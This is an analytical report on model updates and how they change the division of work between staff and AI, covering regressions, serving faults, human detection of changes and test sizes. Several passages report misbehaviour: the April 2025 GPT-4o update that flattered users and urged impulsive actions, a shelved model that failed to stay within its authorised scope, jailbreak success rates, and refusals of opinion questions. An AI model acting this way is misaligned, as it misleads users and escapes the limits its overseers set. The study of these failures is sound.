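How closely an organisation needs to watch its division of work between people and AI depends on how often new models do worse at work the old ones did well. If this is rare, the organisation can adopt new versions, review the division from time to time and lose little. If it is common, the organisation needs checks before adoption, pinned versions or staff who are ready to take work back. How often it happens is the first of the four disputed questions.

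### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The 2023 argument over GPT-4 is confusing because the study behind it has two versions with different figures. The first version tested the models on 500 prime numbers. *ChatGPT’s performance is declining in some areas* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from over 97% in March to 2% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to this version.

The reply *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* attributed the fall to changed behaviour, because GPT-4 had switched its usual guess from prime to composite and had hardly any ability to lose. The reply's own test used 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, with no factor below 30 so that a model couldn't take a shortcut such as looking at the last digit. GPT-3.5 was equally bad at the task, and its usual guess had changed from composite to prime. The reply suggested that fine-tuning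 might have included more questions about one kind of number. It also objected to the coding test, which had failed any answer that contained anything besides code, even when the code was right.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* in ways that meet both objections. The new test had 500 primes and 500 composites, and the researchers also marked the code after removing the extra text. These are GPT-4's results in the revised study:

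| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code that runs as delivered and passes its tests | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with the extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Questions answered by an agent that searches Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
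| Opinion questions it was willing to answer | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions it answered directly | 21% | 5% |

(A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, again and again, ends at 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1.)

The March score of 84% weakens the claim that GPT-4 had no primality-testing ability to lose, because always guessing "prime" would score only 50% on the new test. Much of the disagreement is probably due to the different composites used. The revised study drew its composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of the composites in that range are even, and about 95% have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with factors that small. So the March version could probably recognise composites with small factors but called most of the others prime.

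The two sides even interpret the same answer differently. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version listed every prime it needed to try, wrote that none of them divided the number, and correctly concluded that it was prime. Chen, Zaharia and Zou present this as correct reasoning, while Narayanan and Kapoor call it pretence because the model never wrote out a division. Narayanan and Kapoor admit, though, that the line between checking and pretending to check is unclear.

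Most of the fall occurred because the June version didn't follow the prompt's instruction to think step by step. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, and the June version's averaged four, enough for "Yes" or "No". Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of about 9 points. With it, the gap was 33 points. Narayanan and Kapoor's main point therefore still holds after the revision. A change in how GPT-4 responded to a standard prompt caused most of the fall, and a different prompt might have reversed some of it.

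A workflow can break even when the model gets better at the task. By June, GPT-4 was writing correct code for 35 of the 50 problems, up from 26, but because of extra text in its answers, only 5 ran as delivered.

The same update that broke the other pipeline improved the Wikipedia agent. In March GPT-4 could find a right answer but fail to put it in the format the agent's software expected, and the software returned an error message. In June the software could read far more of its answers. Small formatting details were enough to break or repair a pipeline. When a prompt asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, because it capitalised the first letter of the answer.

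A small change in a score can hide a larger change in the answers. On the medical questions, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. The model must therefore have gone from right to wrong on between 4.2% and 8.2% of all the questions, and the other changes either fixed an error or replaced one error with another. Chance explains only some changes of this kind. On the opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, while running the same version twice changed 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June.

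The study doesn't show how large an update's effects usually are. Its three researchers chose simple tasks to demonstrate that substantial drift happens, and they say they weren't attempting a full assessment. They compared two dated snapshots that developers could choose between, so Chishti and colleagues aren't quite right to cite the fall in runnable code as having happened without any version change. A developer who had pinned the March version would have avoided the fall until OpenAI withdrew that version.

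### Losses behind a rising average

Sheng and Lu give a better idea of how common losses are, since they studied ordinary updates across several model families. The five main updates were Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They ran the old and new versions on six benchmarks and, for each pair, measured the share of questions the old version had answered correctly that the new one got wrong.

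| Benchmark | Change in accuracy, in points | Old successes that the new version failed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25–29% |
| GPQA (multiple choice, graduate-level science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29–47% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3–24% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5–55% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10–25% |
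| MBPP (short programs) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10–14% |

The new version was more accurate than the old one in 29 of the 30 comparisons. But in half of the 30, it failed on about a fifth or more of the cases the old one had got right. This rate was highest for Mistral on MATH, where the new version solved slightly more problems overall but failed on 248 of the 449 that the old one had solved.

Even a large gain in accuracy did not prevent losses. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma gained 14.2 points but got 25% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, while Llama 3.1 dropped 0.6 points and lost 29%. Someone who knew only the two average scores could hardly have told how many answers had gone from right to wrong.

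These rates probably overstate the problem for a business that uses a leading commercial model. All the models in the five updates are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and Lu switched off the reasoning mode in the one that had it. On GPQA the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the old successes were lucky and losing them matters little. Each model also answered each question only once. Sheng and Lu cite an argument by Cacioli that repeated sampling measures such changes more reliably, because a borderline answer may flip between right and wrong for trivial reasons. The lowest rate, 2.6%, came from Qwen 3 on school mathematics, which its predecessor already did well.

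Commercial models regress too, though, as Google's Gemini did in the upgrade described earlier.

Occasional losses would be easier to manage if people could predict where they would occur. Sheng and Lu tested whether a new version tends to fail on the cases its predecessor was least confident about. They measured how often the old model had given a regression a lower confidence score than a case both versions got right, which would be 50% if confidence carried no information. The figure was 74 to 84% on MMLU-Pro, so confidence predicted regressions fairly well there, and 55 to 70% on MATH. On the programming benchmarks, it was 44 to 64% for HumanEval, hardly better than chance, while for MBPP it was 59 to 70% for four of the updates and 48% for Gemma. The old model's confidence is therefore only a rough guide to where its successor will fail at mathematics or programming.

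They also looked at a much bigger jump, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which raised accuracy by an average of 29 points. The figure for MMLU-Pro was 30%, which reversed the pattern, so the regressions tended to be cases the old model had been more confident about. This figure is imprecise because the old model was weak and left few successes to study. But it is worrying for anybody who checks less because a new model is much more capable, since users would have had most reason to trust the old model on the cases that regressed.

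No signal that Sheng and Lu tried was best for every task and update, and combining signals rarely helped. The new model's confidence did well on MMLU-Pro, at 82 to 85%, when the researchers considered only questions the old model had got right. Picking out those questions requires an answer key, which nobody has in real work, and on the full set of questions the figure dropped to between 59 and 63%.

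Sheng and Lu then tried sending the 10% of cases that looked riskiest back to the old model. In three examples that compared the two versions' probabilities, this repaired 27% to 31% of the regressions, while sending back cases picked at random repaired about 10%. It also discarded correct answers from the new model. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one example, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third.

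The average gain is also misleading for dividing work because an organisation gives a model the tasks it already does well, where an update has the least to add. Model 1 got 784 of the insurer's 800 routine claims right. A new version could fix at most 16 claims, but it could get any of the 784 wrong. If it failed on even 2.6% of them, the lowest of Sheng and Lu's thirty rates, it would lose 20 claims, more than the 16 it could gain. The real rate may be lower on work a model does this well, but the odds of a net gain are still better on the unusual claims, where Model 1 got 60 out of 200 wrong.

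Optimists and pessimists about updates can both be right within one office. Updates mostly help with tasks the staff still do, because a model that was bad at them has room to improve. They are riskier for tasks the model already does, where a light review is least adequate.

### The update that flattered users

Benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are correct, but an update can also change how a model treats people. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

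OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it started going back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so the change could reach a huge number of people in that time.

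The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting flattery.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update based on the user results. The company later called this the wrong decision. The update was a gain by the measures OpenAI used, so somebody has to decide what to measure before counting gains and losses.

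OpenAI also didn't proactively announce the update, which it expected to be subtle. It admits that its release notes didn't describe the changes in enough detail, and has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Suppose an adjuster had been using ChatGPT to challenge her reasons before she refused a claim. After the update, it might have agreed with her almost every time, even when she was wrong, and so failed at the job she gave it. Its knowledge of insurance would not have changed, and a regression set of claims with right and wrong answers might have shown no difference.

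OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness, and describes rolling back only one. That one failure doesn't show that most updates are bad. Published accounts also can't establish how often smaller faults occur, because providers have more reason to write about a failure that angered the public than about a minor one.

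### The same model, served badly

Answers can also get worse when the model hasn't changed. Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving system intermittently degraded Claude's responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains each fault in unusual detail.

The first began on 5 August, when the system started sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, which unintentionally sent far more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests were affected. The system also tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30%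 of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on 25 August. It occasionally made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, for example, or obvious errors in code. The third arose when new code, meant to improve how the system picks each word, exposed a hidden bug that sometimes excluded the most probable word. Its effects depended on unrelated details, including which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

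How much the faults affected users depended on which provider they used. On Amazon's service, the misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected fewer than 0.0004%. The second fault affected neither service. Two companies using the same pinned version could therefore have had different results on the same day, and testing the model through one provider would not have revealed a problem at another.

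As an invented example, suppose the insurer's routine claims had gone through the faulty system, and the model decided 80% of misrouted claims correctly instead of 98%. With 0.8% of claims misrouted, the office would have made about one extra error in a month. If the rate of the worst hour had lasted the whole month, it would have made 23 extra errors. The damage from one fault can range from negligible to serious within weeks, while the model's name and version stay the same.

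Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company says it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load, and its account supports that in this case, since all three causes were mistakes. But for someone dividing work between people and AI, the reason for a decline matters less than how long it lasts, and the misrouting went on for a month before Anthropic deployed the first fix.

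A later incident began in the harness. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* describes the sequence. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. In late March, it tried to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The agent kept working but lost track of why it had chosen its earlier steps. On 16 April, a new instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer. In Anthropic's tests, this lowered two Opus models' performance by 3%.

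Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April. Developers who called the same models directly from their own software were unaffected, because the models hadn't changed. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* connects the episode to an industry-wide shortage of computing power. If that shortage lasts, providers will still have reason to adjust how much reasoning a model does. A default setting can affect results as much as a minor release.

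These incidents support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a model's capabilities stay roughly constant while its behaviour varies, since none involved a loss of ability in the model itself. But that constancy protects users less than it seems to, because the training, standing instructions, servers and harness also affect how well the model does the work.

### Ability and permission

A release can also be clearly more capable without letting people hand over more work. To delegate a task, a user needs a model that can do it and that will use only the systems and take only the actions the user has authorised. Ability tests measure only whether the model can do the task.

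In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), a Reuters summary of the Wall Street Journal's account, says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The newer version number did not mean that the model could safely be left to work alone. An organisation that had planned to reassign work in October because of the new model would have had to keep its existing division of work.

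A more accurate model can be a worse one to delegate to. Suppose that in a month of 1,000 claims, one model makes 40 errors and never exceeds its authority, while a newer one makes 20 errors but takes two unauthorised actions. At €1,000 an error, the newer model saves €20,000. If each unauthorised action costs more than €10,000, for example because the model has changed a customer's bank details, the office should keep the older model on this work or give the newer one fewer permissions. For harms too serious to price, the office would need a fixed limit instead, as *RADE* proposes.

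Safeguards can also change what work a model is suitable for. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Suppose one set of safeguards blocks requests about breaking into computer systems and the other allows them for approved customers. A security team with the less restricted version could use it to look for weaknesses in the team's own network. A team with the more restricted version would have to give that job to a person, even though the underlying model is equally capable of it.

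A provider can move this boundary in an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023. The June version answered fewer sensitive questions than the March version and was harder to trick. When the sensitive questions were wrapped in a well-known prompt that asked the model to play an amoral chatbot, the March version answered 78% of them and the June version 31%. Most people would count that as an improvement. But the June version also declined most of an opinion survey that the March version had answered almost in full, leaving about 1,140 more of the 1,506 questions unanswered. In the published survey example, the reason it gave for refusing was that the question was subjective.

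Chishti and colleagues found a similar effect on a much smaller scale. When they asked Claude models to produce structured data from a prompt with some information missing, the older Haiku 3.5 produced it, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns. Returning an empty result may well have been right, but it would still have sent the task back to whoever used to do it. A program that accepted the empty result as valid could also have passed it on unnoticed.

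Refusals are easier to plan for than wrong answers, because someone usually notices that the work hasn't been done. But an update can cause many of them in a single day. If an update made the model refuse to decide any routine claim that mentions an injury, and one in ten does, the insurer's staff would have 80 more claims to decide that month, or 40 hours of work, even if the model were as accurate as before on everything else.

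## Whether people notice a changed model and adjust

When an update makes a model refuse work, staff soon find out. They have a harder time noticing that it makes more mistakes or gets different cases wrong. If people can spot such changes and adjust, an organisation can let its staff decide much of how work is divided between themselves and the model, as supporters of adaptable allocation want. Otherwise, somebody has to tell staff what has changed or reassign the work for them.

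### Two face-recognition models

The most direct test involves Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website where people try to identify soldiers in old photographs. A user submits a portrait, face-recognition software returns similar faces, and the user decides whether any show the same person. For *What Lies Beneath?* (2025), Mohanty, Lim and Luther built a copy of the search page and recruited 252 people online to do eight searches each. Every search used one of two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021, and participants didn't know which.

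On these photographs, the newer model found 76% of the correct matches and the older one found 54%. The newer model also returned about 20 faces per search, compared with 378 for the older one. From the second search on, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous search. The screen showed them the number of results, the waiting time and their own accuracy rating for both searches.

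Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in 48.87% of the 1,764 comparisons. They were right 56.98% of the time when it had changed and 38.38% when it hadn't, and Mohanty and colleagues interpret this to mean that participants were better at identifying changes. But participants reported a change in 61.62% of the comparisons where there was none, more often than when there was one. They tended to answer "different" whether or not the model had changed. Based on these figures, someone who always answered "different" would have been right about 56% of the time.

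The number of results would have been a good clue, but neither it nor the waiting time had a significant effect on participants' answers. Participants relied on how accurate each model had seemed. The portrait usually changed between searches too, so they could easily attribute a difference to the photograph.

Participants still rated the newer model as more accurate, with an average of 33.6 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18.3 for the older one. These averages come from about 1,000 searches with each model, and someone comparing only two searches could miss the difference.

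Their own results changed less than the models' did:

| Participants' results | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the faces they called a match that were right | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Recall: share of the correct matches in the results that they found | 56.1% | 62.6% |
| False positives: share of wrong faces they called a match when the results held no right one | 25.4% | 27.5% |

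Only the rise in recall was statistically significant. Mohanty and colleagues describe this as no measurable improvement, which seems too pessimistic. Their measure of recall covers only the correct matches that the model returned, and the newer model returned more of these. Multiplying the rates for the two stages gives a rough estimate that people and software together found 30% of all correct matches with the older model (0.54 × 0.56) and 48% with the newer one (0.76 × 0.63).

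Participants also worked differently with the newer model. They spent 16.7 seconds less on each search, scrolled through about 12 fewer results and were more likely to call a face a match. These changes depended on which model they actually had. Believing that the model had changed led them to scroll through two more results but otherwise made almost no difference.

So people can adjust to a new model without noticing the change, at least when they look at its results every time. This helps a claims adjuster less if she has to decide which claims to check, because she decides before looking, based on what she believes about the model.

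### Ten regular users

In April 2023 the real website added the newer model beside the older one, with a button for switching between them. Mohanty and colleagues asked ten active users to investigate ten photographs each over two weeks and keep a diary. The users knew which model was new, but nobody told them how it differed.

They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. Some liked the old model's long lists because a match might be far down the page. Others found looking through hundreds of faces exhausting, and one tended to give up after the first 50.

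In the diaries, users also explained how they thought the models worked, and many of their explanations conflict. Two users thought the old model was slower, although both models took the same time to retrieve results. One user concluded that the new model could read words attached to the photographs. Another thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while somebody else thought the old model considered a wider range of features.

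Theories like these can affect how people divide the work. If an adjuster sees a new model handle one handwritten letter correctly and decides that it can now read handwriting, she may stop reading the letters herself. The ten users had used the old model and could run both models on the same photograph, yet they disagreed about what had changed. Ten people are too few to show how common such theories are, but the diaries suggest that people learn very little from being told a model is "new".

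### When people do notice

People did better in an experiment reported in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020). The researchers showed 153 online workers three rounds of 30 images, with boxes that a system had supposedly drawn around human faces. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% for some workers, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 errors in total.

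Afterwards, the three groups' ratings of how the system had changed differed clearly and in the right direction. Participants registered a rise more strongly than a fall. Compared with the group whose system stayed the same, ratings of change were 1.37 standard deviations higher after a rise and 0.50 lower after a fall.

Workers could see that the system was getting worse, but their trust in it didn't differ significantly from that of workers whose system was improving. With 153 people, the experiment could have missed a small difference. The half of the workers who had to correct the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, regardless of how its accuracy changed. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it more memorable. Staff who correct a model's work all day may therefore think worse of it than colleagues who only read the results.

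Differences between the two experiments probably explain why only one group noticed. Anybody can see whether a box contains a face, so the workers learned of each error immediately. They also saw 30 similar images at each level of accuracy, and the number of errors in a round rose from three to nine or fell by the same amount. The people searching for soldiers were not given the correct answers, and their model could switch back and forth from one search to the next.

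Most offices are more like the second case. Model 2's extra errors on routine claims are hard to notice in a small batch, and the staff may not hear about them until a customer appeals.

A large number of users can sometimes detect a change that one person can't. In 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse, a problem Anthropic's own evaluations missed. But people also report changes that never happened. When people compared face-recognition models, they reported a change in most of the cases where there was none. An office should therefore compare the number of complaints with the usual number before concluding that its model has changed.

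### Trust after a run of errors

Even when people notice errors, their trust may take a long time to adjust to the model's reliability. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a betting game. A simulated AI answered 60 questions and gave its confidence in each answer. Players bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right, then learned the result. The questions were about invented facts, so players had little to judge by except the AI's confidence.

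One group saw an AI whose confidence was a reasonable guide to its accuracy throughout. A second group saw an AI that gave five confident wrong answers after the tenth question, then behaved normally for the remaining 45. The second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the first group, and earned 4.0 cents a question instead of 5.2 after the wrong answers.

Players recovered their ability to judge the AI's answers sooner than their trust in it. In the last 20 questions, those who had seen the five errors were 90% accurate at judging whether the AI was right, compared with 92% for the first group. But they still bet less, at 5.3 cents compared with the first group's 6.8. Confident errors in either mathematics or trivia also lowered players' bets on both subjects.

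The model in this game was never updated, but a provider could easily cause the same pattern by releasing a faulty version and withdrawing it a few days later. Staff might then keep withholding work from the restored model. A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets, so how long the errors continue seems to matter.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found the opposite problem, in which people relied on an AI that had become worse. With good advice, participants' final choice was an advantageous move 69.6% of the time. This fell to 20.8% in the five rounds after the advice got worse, and recovered only to 32.8% in the next five. Their initial answers, given without help, did not change significantly, so the harm came from how they used the advice. Of the 48 people whose earlier results were good enough to compare, only four returned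 to 90% of their previous level.

The players who lost trust and the participants who kept following bad advice both changed their behaviour too little for the AI they now had. The second group may have been slow to adjust partly because they had only ten rounds to recover. *Learning to Trust* (2026) is more encouraging. Its participants learned over repeated trials to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even to use one that was more confident when it was less accurate. But a new model can have different faults, and people then have to start learning again, as Bansal and colleagues' workers did after an incompatible update.

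### Showing people what has changed

A provider or an employer can speed up that learning by showing people how the new version differs. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) compared several ways of doing so. In the experiment, 280 people trained a simulated agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. They corrected its moves in five rounds, and after each round the researchers replaced it with an updated agent that best matched the corrections. The researchers warned participants that an update could still make the agent worse overall.

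One group only read a notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. They saw the agents on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the agents' scores differed most.

Which board people saw mattered most when the update was harmful. People who saw the board with the largest difference chose the better agent, the one with the higher average score over 18 boards, 72.7% of the time. People who saw the board they had corrected chose it only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted 58% of the harmful updates. They had watched the new agent do well on that board and assumed it was better on others.

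Participants were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration, so an employer can't find the better one by asking staff which they like. For the insurer, the equivalent of the best demonstration would be a set of past claims with known correct outcomes that Model 1 and Model 2 decide differently. The set should include routine claims that only Model 1 gets right and unusual ones that only Model 2 gets right. It should also include the number of each, because an adjuster can't tell from a striking example how often to expect it.

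Evidence on plain notices is thinner. The group that received only a notice finished with worse agents, scoring an average of 8.11, against 9.77 for the group that saw the largest differences. But people in the notice-only group couldn't reject an update, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the notice. Solomon and colleagues cite work by Pareek and others in which a simple notice of an update helped to repair trust after failures. Such a notice could be useful when a fault has been fixed, but harmful if it restores trust in a model that hasn't improved. Mohanty and colleagues suggest testing whether people prefer a worse model when told it is new and improved.

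### Effort in the wrong place

The harm from misjudging a model depends on what people do with the judgement. Qi and Wang (2026) describe this mathematically in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. They consider a worker with a fixed number of hours who sets up each project, lets the AI attempt it and then spends time *t* checking and correcting the result. More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects.

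If *a* is the AI's chance of getting a project right, *t*₀ the setup time and *C* the total time available, the expected number of successful projects is

[1 − (1 − *a*)e⁻ᵗ] × *C* ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

The worker chooses *t* to maximize this, based on what they believe *a* to be. In Qi and Wang's model, *a* rises with the AI's scale, and the worker misjudges by how much.

Suppose an adjuster has 100 hours and needs 15 minutes to set up each claim. Five minutes of checking corrects 63% of the AI's errors and ten minutes corrects 86%. The table applies the formula to these invented numbers.

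| AI's real accuracy | What the adjuster believes | Minutes of checking per claim | Claims handled | Claims right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 8.7 | 253 | 209 |
| 29% | 50% | 4.5 | 308 | 219 |
| 50% | 75% | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| 50% | 50% | 4.5 | 308 | 245 |
| 50% | 0% | 8.7 | 253 | 231 |

The second and third rows show the paradox. The adjuster overrates both versions of the AI because she assumes that accuracy improves with scale twice as fast as it does. When the AI's accuracy rises from 29% to 50%, she stops checking its work. Correct claims fall from 219 to 200, fewer than she would get right without any AI.

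Underrating the AI does less harm than overrating it in this model. An adjuster who thinks the better AI is useless still gets 231 claims right, because the AI solves some of them before she starts checking. That is 14 fewer than an adjuster who judges the AI accurately, while the overconfident adjuster gets 45 fewer. The model also leaves out any harm from a wrong claim beyond the time spent on it. If each one cost the insurer €1,000, the 200 wrong claims in the third row would make overrating the AI far worse.

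Qi and Wang assume that a larger AI is always more accurate, so their model doesn't include regressions, but the same reasoning applies to regressions. If Model 2 is less accurate than Model 1 on routine claims, an adjuster who was right about Model 1 and keeps that belief will overrate Model 2 and check too little.

Experience may not correct the belief. Qi and Wang point out that feedback varies from task to task and that models may change faster than people learn about them. People also tend to find out whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice, as when the insurer's office never learned how well Model 3 handled unusual claims.

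Qi and Wang cite an experiment by METR with experienced software developers, though they report none of their own. The developers expected AI to make them more than 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it and still believed afterwards that it had saved them time. The experiment dates from 2025, and newer tools may well save time, but the result shows that experts can misjudge an AI's effect on their own work even after using it.

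### Experts over months

These results come mostly from short sessions with people recruited online. The betting game took about 7 minutes, the face-box task 14 and the grid game 25. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that longer use might make changes easier to detect. Their diary study followed experienced users doing real work, but it lasted two weeks and involved only ten people, who knew when they were using the new model.

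Researchers don't yet know how professionals respond over several months when the language model they use every day changes. Professionals know the work better than online recruits and may recognise a strange answer at once. But they have established habits, and an unchanged screen gives them as little warning as a nearly identical cockpit gives a pilot. They also get feedback more slowly than the players in any of these games, and the model may change again before they have finished learning about it.

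A useful trial would follow adjusters through several model updates and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would be told nothing about the changes, another would get a short notice, and the third would see a set of claims on which the old and new models disagree. The researchers would need to record which claims each adjuster checked as well as how much she said she trusted the model, because workers in the face-box experiment noticed a decline without reporting less trust.

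An insurance office can run a small test of whether its adjusters know where a new model makes mistakes. A month after a release, it could give each adjuster 40 past claims, half of which the new model gets wrong, and ask her to pick the 20 she would most want to check. Picking at random would catch 10 of the 20 errors on average. An adjuster who catches 17 knows the new model well enough to help decide where its work needs checking. If most of the staff catch about 10, the office shouldn't leave that decision to them.

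## Whether testing can keep pace with releases

If staff can't reliably tell where a changed model makes mistakes, an organisation has to find out by testing. A test helps only if it finishes while the model it measured is still in use.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one index of what language models can do. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The leader changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so not every change was a clear advance.

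An office that uses one provider can ignore most of those changes, but a single provider releases new models almost as often. According to Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, then GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 at intervals of 98, 28, 84 and 49 days. The intervals between Anthropic's Opus models from 4.1 to 4.8 were 111, 73, 70 and 42 days. On average, each company's customers had a new main model to consider every nine to eleven weeks.

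Specialists struggle with this pace too. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but equipment and tasks break, and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. In 2026, its list of unmeasured recent models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

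### How many cases a test needs

A test score is partly luck, because a different sample of cases would have given a different score. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (called power) of detecting a real one. If the old version's accuracy is *p*₁ and the new one's is *p*₂, and each answers a separate sample, the number of cases each version needs is about

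*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% takes about 2,200 cases per version. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many.

Giving both versions the same cases is cheaper, because only the answers that flip between right and wrong matter. If *d* is the share that flip, the number becomes

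*n* = 7.85 × [*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose the new version loses 3% of the cases and gains 1%. Then *d* is 0.04 and the test needs about 780 cases, of which about 31 will flip. If it loses 6% and gains 4%, accuracy still falls by two points, but the test needs about 1,950 cases, so most of the reduction in test size disappears. Sheng and Lu's small models often lost a tenth or more of their old successes, so an office shouldn't assume that few cases will flip.

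As a rough guide, Commey suggests 400 to 600 cases per version to detect a five-point difference. That is about right for a model that is correct more than 90% of the time, but detecting a fall from 70% to 65% takes almost 1,400 cases per version. The sets of 50 to 200 cases that he recommends running after every change are good for catching large failures. An office that runs the same 200 cases on both versions can reliably detect a fall of about five points if the new version gets right 1% of cases that the old one got wrong, but it will often miss a fall of two points.

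These numbers are for one class of task. An office with ten classes needs about 7,800 shared cases to look for a two-point fall in each. It also has a 40% chance of seeing at least one false change (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so before moving any work, it should run more cases in any class that seems to have changed.

The answers must then be graded. Commey estimates that grading 1,000 answers costs $1,000 or more with people and $10 to $50 with another language model. Grading 7,800 answers would therefore cost at least $7,800 with people, or $78 to $390 with a model. The cheaper method can be a false economy, because grading errors make real changes harder to detect. With Verint's automatic grader, which accepted more than a third of wrong answers, a real two-point fall would look like a one-point fall, and detecting it with separate samples would take about 16,000 cases per version instead of 2,200.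 A sensible compromise is to have people grade a sample and use the results to correct the automatic scores, as Verint did.

Running each case several times doesn't replace having more cases. METR gives a model six attempts at each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts therefore added information on only about a third of the tasks. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how many runs are enough.

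### When a precise answer matters

To divide work, the office also has to compare each model with its staff. This table applies the first formula to the insurer's models, with the staff right on 95% of both kinds of claim. The last column shows how many correct decisions the office would lose each month by choosing the model or the staff, whichever is less accurate.

| Model and kind of claim | Model's accuracy | Claims each side must decide | Monthly loss from a wrong choice |
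|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, unusual | 70% | about 30 | 50 |
| Model 3, routine | 99% | about 280 | 32 |
| Model 1, routine | 98% | about 590 | 24 |
| Model 2 or 3, unusual | 97% | about 1,500 | 4 |
| Model 2, routine | 94% | about 8,200 | 8 |

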